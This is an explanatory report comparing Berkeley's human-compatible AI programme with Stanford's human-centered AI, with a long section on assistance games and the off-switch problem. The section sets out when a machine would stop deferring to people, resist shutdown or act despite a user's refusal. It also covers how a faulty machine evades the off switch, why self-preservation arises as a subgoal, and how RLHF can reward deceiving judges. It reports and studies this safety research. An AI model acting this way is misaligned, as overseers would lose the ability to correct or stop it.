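# Human-compatible AI and human-centered AI: Berkeley's and Stanford's framings compared

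## The two institutes and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Human-compatible AI is the programme of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Researchers there want machines to pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, so that people can keep control of the machines. Human-centered AI is the programme of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which opened in 2019. Its members consider AI's effects on users, communities and society when they design it, study it and advise on governing it. They prefer systems that augment people to those that replace them.

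"Human-compatible AI" and "human-centered AI" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but to people who follow arguments about AI they can sound like opposing sides. This is because researchers who worry about AI have for some years been divided, often with bad feeling, into an "AI safety" camp and an "AI ethics" camp. It is less clear whether Berkeley and Stanford are actually divided this way.

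### CHAI at Berkeley

Russell was already a leading figure when he started CHAI. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, calls Russell's co-written book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook for AI students. CHAI's launch notice, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), is dated 29 August and credits a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy listed seven collaborators, six computer scientists and a psychologist, at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Their likely topics included how a machine might infer values from text and video, what it should do with goals whose terms people have only partly defined, such as "health" and "death", and how to describe human values when people are inconsistent.

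The center's aim, according to CHAI's *About*, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". CHAI reasons that if AI research keeps succeeding at building machines that achieve whatever objective they have, some machines will eventually outdo people across a wide range of objectives and settings. People cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and some may be harmful and irreversible. CHAI calls this a problem of control and wants the field to prioritize behaviour that researchers can show to be good for people over the ability to achieve arbitrary objectives. Its best-known technical proposal is the assistance game, a formal game in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing them in advance.

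The word "provably" makes that aim demanding. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) explains that it isn't enough for a system to seem to work. Someone must be able to prove that it will work across a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones. For example, programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level seemed to work until CHAI researchers beat one with a silly strategy that would not have fooled a human player. This shows why good performance is weak evidence of reliability. It doesn't show that anyone can prove a system reliable, especially a large language model, whose inner workings Russell says nobody understands.

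CHAI is a small group within the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and Russell describes it as a hub "focused on technical AI safety". In the year to spring 2023 it added three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated faculty and two graduate students, and its student researchers published 32 papers. Beyond technical safety, its work that year covered recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see on social media), which Russell says are already causing preventable harm, and the wider social effects of AI. CHAI also acknowledges that its goal involves the social sciences, since what counts as beneficial depends on facts about people.

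### Stanford HAI

Stanford HAI began with two neighbours talking in their driveways. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost of the university, that the people creating AI were mostly white men and did not represent the millions it affected. According to Stanford Magazine's *New Institute Prompts Focus on People-Friendly AI* (2019), she was thinking of facial recognition that failed on dark skin and racially biased systems for parole hearings and loans. She also liked to mention scissors, which people designed for right-handed users for thousands of years.

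Li and Etchemendy announced Stanford's initiative on 18 October 2018. *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (Stanford HAI, 2018) lists job insecurity, machine-made content that blurs fact and fiction, and biased machine learning among the worrying changes, alongside benefits such as better medical diagnosis and safer cars. Li and Etchemendy write of AI, "We can't control something so diffuse", but add that people can still guide it. This does not quite contradict CHAI's statement of purpose, because they mean a technology that thousands of groups develop in many countries, whereas Russell's center means the behaviour of a particular machine.

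The institute opened on 18 March 2019, led by Li and Etchemendy. Its mission, as Adams reported in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, was to advance AI "research, education, policy and practice to improve the human condition". The wording has changed little over time. Synced's *Fei-Fei Li Named Co-Director of Stanford’s New Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018) has "to benefit humanity" instead of "to improve the human condition", and Stanford HAI's *About* now gives the mission as advancing humanity "through AI and data science". The mission excludes very little, and the institute was correspondingly large when it opened, with 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools, by Adams's count. It had already supported about 55 research teams, on subjects as different as refugee resettlement and hospital intensive care.

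On 4 May 2026 Stanford merged the institute with Stanford Data Science, another university initiative, and kept the HAI name. James Landay, a computer scientist and one of HAI's four founders, continued as director. Li became co-chair of its advisory council, with former Stanford president John Hennessy, and took a new post advising the university's current president on AI. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) sets out three lines of work for the combined body: using AI and data science for discovery in other fields, changing education, and examining and shaping AI's effects on society. Only the work on society overlaps much with the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Landay is also working out what "human-centered" should require of a project in practice.

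### What the two camps disagree about

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist who had just started a year's leave to work at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who says openly that his sympathies lie with AI safety, retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) and finds the remark exaggerated, though less so than he would like.

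The safety camp fears that humans will lose control of AI. According to Häggström, AI safety is mainly about what happens once AI is capable enough to compete with humanity for control, and about preventing a system with the wrong goals from taking over and perhaps killing everyone. The risk of harm on this scale is usually called catastrophic, or existential if humanity could go extinct. People in the ethics camp worry about problems that deployed systems already cause, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and the misinformation they spread, invasions of privacy, the use of other people's intellectual property, and the energy used in training. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), an early press account of the split, gives the example of a system that refuses women credit card limits it would grant to equally qualified men.

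The common contrast between "near-term" and "long-term" issues describes this dispute poorly. Bias will be around for the foreseeable future, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary*, and many people in the safety camp expect the events they fear within years.

Researchers' papers are a better guide to how the two camps differ than what they say about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. Words such as "disparity", "injustice" and "recourse" were distinctive of the ethics papers. "Catastrophic" was distinctive of the safety papers, but so were terms for software bugs and for inputs unlike a system's training data. The risks that safety papers discussed most often were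 fairly mundane, such as poor modelling choices, overfitting and unreliable benchmarks. Extinction is a fair summary of what the safety camp fears most, but its members spend much of their time on more ordinary problems.

The camps also disagree about what a failure is. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say that safety researchers tend to diagnose a mis-specified objective, meaning that the machine pursued the goal it had and the goal was wrong. Ethics researchers tend to see a sociotechnical failure, which software, people and institutions produce together, often by carrying old inequities into a new system. Roytburg and Miller summarize the difference as control versus justice. Piper's credit card case can illustrate both views. A safety researcher might ask what the lender's objective left out and how to build a system that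 would detect the gap. An ethics researcher would want to know who chose that objective, whose past records the model learned from, and whether a woman the lender turned down can contest the decision.

Each camp has a standard complaint about the other. The ethics camp argues that work on speculative catastrophes diverts limited talent, money and public attention from people whom AI is harming now, many of them in groups that already have little power. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the foremost concern should be preventing massive suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause.

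The complaint became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Bristow and colleagues describe how other researchers who study the harms of AI attacked the letter for focusing on speculative dangers and overlooking the damage the industry was already doing.

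The little available evidence points against the distraction complaint, which rests on the assumption that attention to safety comes out of a fixed pool. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One tracked several measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics after the open letter, and its results suggest a substantial net increase during the rest of that year. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of action on ethics problems. Other events in AI that year could have caused the increase, and Häggström does not call any of this evidence conclusive. Confidence in the complaint is therefore premature, though a narrower version, about particular grants or particular regulators' time, could still be true.

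The complaint in the other direction is that ethics recommendations are too vague for engineers to implement. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be correct and still give the person training a model nothing definite to change. This is a real difficulty, but it's unclear how many people in the safety camp raise it. Roytburg and Miller attribute the argument to "an engineering perspective", not to safety researchers, and Bristow and colleagues don't mention vagueness in their long list of the safety camp's grievances. They do record complaints that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophic scenarios without sound arguments and attack the motives of people who raise them. Häggström heard much the same from safety researchers, who almost never objected to ethics work itself but resented the demand that they stop talking. He concluded from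 the literature that the calls to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is a partisan in the dispute, but he says this surprised him because he had expected the two camps to be equally keen to silence each other.

### From two labels to two camps

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) recommends telling the factions in AI debates apart by the words they use for what they fear. One group talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity. Readers who have picked up this habit will take an institute's name as a sign of its faction, so "human-compatible" can easily come to mean safety and "human-centered" to mean ethics.

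The AI safety label fits CHAI. The center describes its focus as technical AI safety, its first major funder paid for it to build up AI safety as an academic field, and Russell signed the 2023 open letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list CHAI among the organisations from which they gathered safety papers.

The case for placing Stanford HAI in the ethics camp is weaker, because it rests on resemblance. Li's worries about parole and loans would fit in at an AI ethics conference. Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, spoke at the institute's opening about flawed policing algorithms and asked which communities would have a voice, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected ethics papers by conference, not by institution, so their method doesn't place HAI in either camp, and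 the institute claims to offer an alternative to "the extremes dominating public conversation". It also named Russell among its first Distinguished Fellows, which would be odd if it had taken sides against AI safety.

Bristow and colleagues question whether AI ethics and AI safety are two distinct camps. They describe the stereotypes of each camp and reject them, arguing that the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people, and that both want stronger regulation and distrust the technology companies. There is still some real separation, since Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within one camp or the other.

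Comparing Berkeley and Stanford therefore requires more detail than a team name gives. This report compares their framings, where a framing is a choice of problem, evidence and remedy. CHAI focuses on the problem of a capable machine with the wrong objective, most wants proof as evidence, and proposes designing machines differently. Researchers at Stanford HAI who work on AI and society start from what AI does to people, look for evidence in how systems behave in the world, and propose remedies ranging from better design to teaching and advice for policymakers. Two people can agree on one of these choices and disagree on another. For example, Russell and Li could both call a biased loan system a serious problem but disagree about how to fix it.

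Where do the two framings disagree, on the problem, the evidence or the remedy? Is that the same disagreement that divides AI ethics from AI safety, or do the two labels only make it sound that way?

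## Human-compatible AI as its advocates argue it

### The standard model and King Midas

Russell's argument begins with how AI researchers have usually defined success. Philosophers and economists have long equated intelligence with acting rationally, which means choosing actions expected to achieve one's objectives. AI researchers built machines to fit that definition. A person supplies an objective, and the machine finds actions that achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls this the standard model and credits it with much progress in planning, perception and learning.

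He thinks it breaks down outside the laboratory. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his October 2026 interview, gives his example of a robot that can only move around a lab. Someone can tell it to go to the lift or greet a visitor and foresee nearly everything that might follow. A machine that works in the real world and has many more possible actions is much harder to instruct safely, because people can seldom write down everything they care about.

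Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell's textbook gives another example, a vacuum-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Both objectives sound sensible at first, so wording them more carefully does little to solve the problem.

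A vacuum cleaner with a bad objective is only a nuisance. Under the standard model, making the machine more intelligent doesn't correct the objective. Even if the machine works out what its owner meant, it still chooses whatever best achieves the objective it has, and understanding the owner only makes it better at predicting them. Greater capability also gives it more ways to achieve the objective, including the unpredictable and irreversible ones that CHAI worries about.

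AI and Faith's review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) quotes him as saying that the standard model works only if the objective is certain to be complete and correct or if people can easily reset the machine. He expects neither condition to hold as AI becomes more powerful. A machine that is switched off can't achieve its objective, or, as Russell likes to put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable machine therefore has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The Cato Institute's review quotes his description of self-preservation as "a useful subgoal of almost any original objective". Acquiring resources is another such subgoal.

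### Three principles

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles to replace the standard model. First, the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. Second, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Third, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. AI and Faith compares the principles to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but Russell's principles are meant to guide the people who design real robots, not to be commands for fictional robots as Asimov's laws were.

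Under the first principle, the machine values its own survival only where surviving helps people. The second principle is the main break with the standard model. A machine that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from a person's objection and will treat it as an obstacle, whereas an uncertain machine can treat it as evidence about what the objective should be. Under the third principle, the machine can learn from all sorts of human behaviour, including giving orders and reaching for the off switch. Russell claims in an abstract for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that uncertainty about the objective produces machines that are more "robust, controllable, and deferential".

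### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these ideas into mathematics three years before the book appeared. Russell was one of the four authors. Their game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
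- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward function that depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants;
- a starting probability distribution over states and values of θ, and a discount factor for later rewards.

Both players receive the same reward, and the human's θ determines it. Only the human observes θ at the start, though both know how likely each value was. On every turn, both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The robot can therefore earn a high reward only by finding out what the human wants and helping to bring it about.

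The obvious alternative is for the robot to infer people's goals by watching them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies a person's goals might try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The second is that people who act efficiently are often poor teachers. Someone who makes coffee quickly doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays too long on the hot plate.

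One of the paper's examples shows why teaching matters. A person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes the person is simply maximizing reward, and that starts with every degree of preference equally likely, would infer a strong liking for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the person is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Because the person and the robot share the same reward, they have an incentive to teach and to learn without being separately instructed to.

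### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same reasoning to the question that worries Russell most. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

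If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), the larger of the action's average value and zero. If it defers to someone who always judges correctly, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot expects E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

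For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Deferring to a person who never errs yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the person blocks the bad case. Even a robot that is 90% sure it is right therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. Here the machine's own objective gives it a positive reason to leave the switch working, without a special rule.

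The result depends on the person judging well. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 9(1 − e) − 0.5e, or 9 − 9.5e.

| Human error rate | Value of deferring | Compared with acting at once (8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | +0.50 |
| 2% | 8.81 | +0.31 |
| 5% | 8.53 | +0.03 |
| 10% | 8.05 | −0.45 |

The robot stops deferring once e exceeds 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. Nearly all of the expected loss from human error comes from the person vetoing a good action, which contributes 9e. Wrongly allowing a bad action adds only 0.5e. More generally, let G be the expected gain from the good cases and L the expected loss from the bad ones. If G is larger than L, the robot stops deferring when e exceeds L/(G + L). This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

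Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss human error and don't think a machine should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They mostly model people who err more often when little is at stake, an assumption that favors deference more than a constant error rate does. If a person wrongly vetoed the good action 3% of the time and wrongly allowed the bad one 16% of the time, deferring would still yield about 8.65 in the earlier numerical example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions about how people err and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality.

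Designers also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible about what people want. A machine with no information about their preferences is useless to them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from this uncertainty grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

### Does uncertainty guarantee deference?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes the human error problem further with an example adapted from Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and considers every value to her between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference, so Rob should ask. But if her answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.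 This could happen because Alice is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically, or because Rob mishears her.

One reply is that such a machine is behaving well. If Rob has good grounds for thinking that Alice will love the hotel and often says no by mistake, perhaps Rob should book it. Neth accepts that this is rational from Rob's point of view, but objects that the outcome then depends on Rob's prior, meaning its starting beliefs about Alice. The off-switch game was appealing because nobody would have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth asks readers to imagine Rob confidently carrying out a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange.

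Under the usual assumptions, a machine would want to hear the answer, but it would not necessarily defer to it. With a 2% error rate, Rob could hear Alice say no and book the hotel anyway.

Neth also questions whether machines will value information at all. The theorem behind the off-switch result assumes that the machine maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability theory. Some alternative decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and machines that follow them may avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so real machines will approximate it, and a machine that knows this can sometimes have reason to turn down free information. This argument seems less pressing than the one about Alice's answers because it depends on how engineers will build future machines, whereas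 people already often give misleading answers.

The surviving defence of Russell's approach is that uncertainty is necessary, even if it is not enough. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person with limited rationality who sends signals to a machine, and they find that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Neth, who presented his paper at a CHAI workshop, does not object to the general idea of teaching machines human preferences as they go along, but he does object to the guarantee. A machine that almost always defers would be a great improvement on the standard model, but Russell's center promises provably beneficial machines, and a single failure could be irreversible.

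### What if the machine's model is wrong?

Neth's Rob has made no mistake in its reasoning, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens to corrigibility when a programmer has made a mistake. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A corrigible machine cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.

In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which applies. There is a 10% chance that the machine's reward formula contains a sign error, so that it computes 54 where the true value is −50. The faulty machine is still uncertain, as Russell's second principle requires. But its formula rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says,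 even if told to shut down. The disaster happens in 5% of games and causes an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can gain in any game.

Carey concludes that people need a shutdown mechanism that works even when most of the machine's design is wrong, for example by relying on one small component that engineers have verified. When he hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can earn 0.9 on average. This fix is also fragile, because the faulty version avoids the situation in which people can press the button if it can find a way to do so.

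Carey grants that the theorems hold if the prior and the reward formula are free of errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed errors in the machine's model as a subject for future work. They also listed the possibility that a machine might disable its off switch, learn about the person's wishes some other way and then decide. Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the machine obeys orders for a set number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts them. Carey answers that a system that handles some kinds of error will remain incorrigible when it meets the others. By 2020 his result was a standard caution in the safety literature, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats it in its discussion of corrigibility.

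Even a correct model may not be enough for the machine to learn what a person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is a limit to what a machine can infer from a person who acts as if alone. For example, someone who wants coffee has to go to the kitchen, while someone who only wants a break would be equally happy in the kitchen or the garden. If the machine starts with even odds, seeing the person walk to the kitchen raises the probability of coffee to only two thirds, however rational the person is. In the solution that the paper analyses, the person acts partly to teach the machine, and the machine interprets the actions accordingly, much as in the paperclip example. That may be a lot to expect of people doing everyday tasks.

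### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject a premise that the objections so far accept, that machines should serve human preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, rather than having a complete set for a machine to discover, and that these values sometimes have no common scale. Someone choosing between a dream job abroad and living near a sick parent may have no such scale for comparing the two, but a reward function requires one.

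They also doubt that behaviour can reveal preferences unless researchers have a good theory of how people go wrong. A machine that sees someone lose at chess could conclude that the person is a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

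Preferences also change, and machines can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, a system that succeeds by shaping what people want counts as aligned, just as one that respects them does. Russell has raised the same worry about recommender systems, which could make users easier to satisfy by altering their tastes.

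Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. This proposal sounds more like the AI ethics camp than the safety camp, though Carroll, one of the coauthors, was at Berkeley when they wrote it.

Russell could reply that he anticipated much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that *Human Compatible* discusses changing preferences, antisocial preferences, and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour and combining those of different people. Russell could also reply that θ can stand for almost anything. In a coding task, it could be a set of tests that the program must pass, and it could presumably also encode the standards of a good assistant. This second reply works well for narrow tasks where people agree on what counts as success.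 It is weaker where values have no common scale, because the game still has to turn θ into a single number. The reply also doesn't settle who should write the standards.

### How developers train language models instead

Companies do not use assistance games to build the most widely used AI systems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes the dominant method as having three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good responses people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's responses, and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer.

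Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF is unsafe for two reasons, even though it learns from human behaviour and so may seem to follow Russell's third principle. The first is that it rewards the model for winning approval, and people sometimes approve of things that don't help them. If a response fools the person judging it, training reinforces the deception. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what the person really wants, so deceiving the person brings no reward. The second reason is that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about the user's goal. Developers usually train it to produce a single highly rated response, which discourages it from asking what the user meant.

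On this view, pretraining has its own problem, because a model that learns to write as people write is learning to act like someone with human goals. Russell and his colleagues warned in 2016 that a robot that learns a person wants coffee should not come to want the coffee for itself. How far that warning applies to a text predictor is an open question.

### How far the method has been built

For almost a decade, the best argument against assistance games was that nobody could make them work at a useful scale. The machine needs an accurate model of how people behave, and it has to plan while uncertain about the goal, which is computationally very hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computational difficulty by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is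 rational. But the games researchers studied remained tiny, with about ten possible goals and tasks such as collecting lemons on a small grid.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The two share a reward of +1 for every correct block that either of them places or removes and −1 for every mistake.

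In their Minecraft experiment, the researchers first tried PPO, a popular algorithm for training by trial and error. The assistant learned that most of its guesses were wrong and ended up building almost nothing. They also tried rewarding it only for its own correct blocks, but noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. This is an example of the King Midas problem they were trying to avoid.

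Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. One neural network predicts the blueprint, the person's next action and how well things are going. It also suggests moves for the assistant. A search procedure uses those predictions to look ahead and choose an action. In tests with simulated people building unfamiliar houses, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

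How the simulated people were modelled mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five volunteers building houses and tried eight ways of modelling them. The worst assistants were trained with simulated people who were rational, or rational apart from random mistakes. The best were trained with models that combined imitation of the volunteers with some planning. This supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint about treating people as noisy maximizers, but it also suggests that assistance games can work without that assumption.

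In a study that followed, 16 participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player and with an assistant that had gone through the equivalent of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The order of the last four varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. The human expert was Carroll, who co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others itself.

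This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than before, and that an uncertain machine can learn usefully from corrections. The evidence for safety is much weaker. The comparison leaves out RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues say would be hard to apply to this task. The assistant had no off switch to protect or disable. It also learned from houses in the same collection as the test houses, so its starting beliefs about what people might want were roughly right. Carey and Neth say designers can't count on that. Every participant also had a precise blueprint, which people seldom have when they decide what they want from life.

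Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might train language models this way. Each message in a conversation would be a move in the game, a second model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the conversation achieved the user's hidden goal. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the user wouldn't raise its score, though fooling the judge might. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the incentive for deception to be smaller if the judge is as powerful as the assistant and can see the goal, but they haven't tested this.

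### Russell's regret about "alignment"

Researchers usually call the problem of making AI do what people want "alignment", a word Russell helped popularize. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a formal definition of "the value alignment problem". In October 2026, Russell said he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it.

He was commenting on OpenAI's decision to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA, he complained that people think the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with humans and knows exactly what they want, a goal he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once, then leave it to run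 by itself.

This is closer to a restatement of Russell's second principle than to the change of heart the headline suggests. He has argued for years that people can't give a machine a complete and correct account of what they want, and an assistance game is a way for a machine to be useful without one. The word he regrets suggests that the job can be finished. If it can't, people will need to correct machines for as long as they use them, so the weaknesses that Carey and Neth found are more serious for his programme than for one that hoped to get the objective right. Russell doesn't propose to rely on the mathematics alone, and in the same interview he called for compulsory government certification of models before release.

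## Human-centered AI as its advocates argue it

### Li's goals and the institute's principles

Russell starts by asking what a machine's objective should be, while Fei-Fei Li starts with the people who make AI and those whose lives it changes. In *How to make AI that's good for people*, a March 2018 New York Times essay that Google reprinted, she called her approach "human-centered AI" and gave it three goals.

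Li's first goal is for AI to reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. An algorithm in her laboratory once captioned a photograph as a man riding a horse but missed that both were bronze. She doubts that machines can anticipate people's needs while they miss things like this, and she expects programmers to need help from fields such as psychology and sociology.

The second goal is to enhance people instead of replacing them. During an operation, software could keep track of routine tasks and guard against fatigue while the surgeon does the work that requires dexterity. Sensors could monitor an elderly person's drug doses, leaving a human carer more time for the person. Li accepts that some people will lose their jobs to AI anyway, so her third goal is for concern about AI's effect on humans to guide each step of its development. She also worries about bias, privacy and international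 rivalry.

When the institute opened a year later, Li and Etchemendy turned these goals into three principles whose key words spell HAI. They write in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019) that researchers must study and forecast AI's *human* impact and guide its development accordingly, that applications should *augment* human capabilities and not replace humans, and that the field must develop *intelligence* "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence". Stanford HAI still organizes its work around these principles.

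The launch principles are an odd mixture. Studying AI's impact is a duty for researchers, augmenting people is a constraint on products, and building subtler intelligence is a scientific ambition that a company with no interest in the other two could share. Li's view that AI is a tool connects them. "Tools don't have independent values", she says in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, so the people who develop and govern AI are responsible for what it does. Russell could agree about the responsibility, but his coffee-fetching robot is a tool that acquires a reason to resist its owner, and none of the launch principles deals with that case.

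### Landay's three levels

An engineer could agree with all of this without changing how they work. James Landay has spent the past few years trying to say what should change. He studies human-computer interaction, or how people use computers, and according to Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024), he was the one who insisted on having "human-centered" in the institute's name.

His target is the phrase "AI for good". A researcher picks a worthy subject, builds something clever and assumes that the benefits will follow. Landay (2025), in *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough*, a lecture to Stanford students, complains that such systems often fail or solve the wrong problem. He wants designers to work at three levels at once:

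- At the user level, they consider the needs and abilities of the people who operate the system, and improve it by testing it with them repeatedly.
- At the community level, they involve the other people whom the system affects, early on and through participatory methods, as Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (2024) puts it.
- At the society level, they forecast wider effects and try to moderate them throughout the project, according to the same talk's abstract in Bay Area Science's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough*.

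Landay adds levels because he thinks AI has many more side effects than earlier computing did, and that they fall on people who never chose to use it. He also wants the work to start early. "This technology is too potent to think about the effects after the fact", he told an audience in May 2025 (MBZUAI, *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future*, 2025).

Reporting from one of the institute's conferences, The Stanford Daily wrote that the institute wants to go beyond keeping a "human in the loop", the common arrangement in which a person gives feedback or makes decisions at several stages of a system's work. The person in the loop of a self-driving car is the driver. Landay's community level adds pedestrians, cyclists and the drivers of other cars, none of whom is in the loop. At the society level he considers the whole city or region, and his slides include the question "Build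 better public transit instead?" This is the most demanding question in the scheme because one possible answer is that nobody should build the product, and a design team at a car company is unlikely to raise it unprompted.

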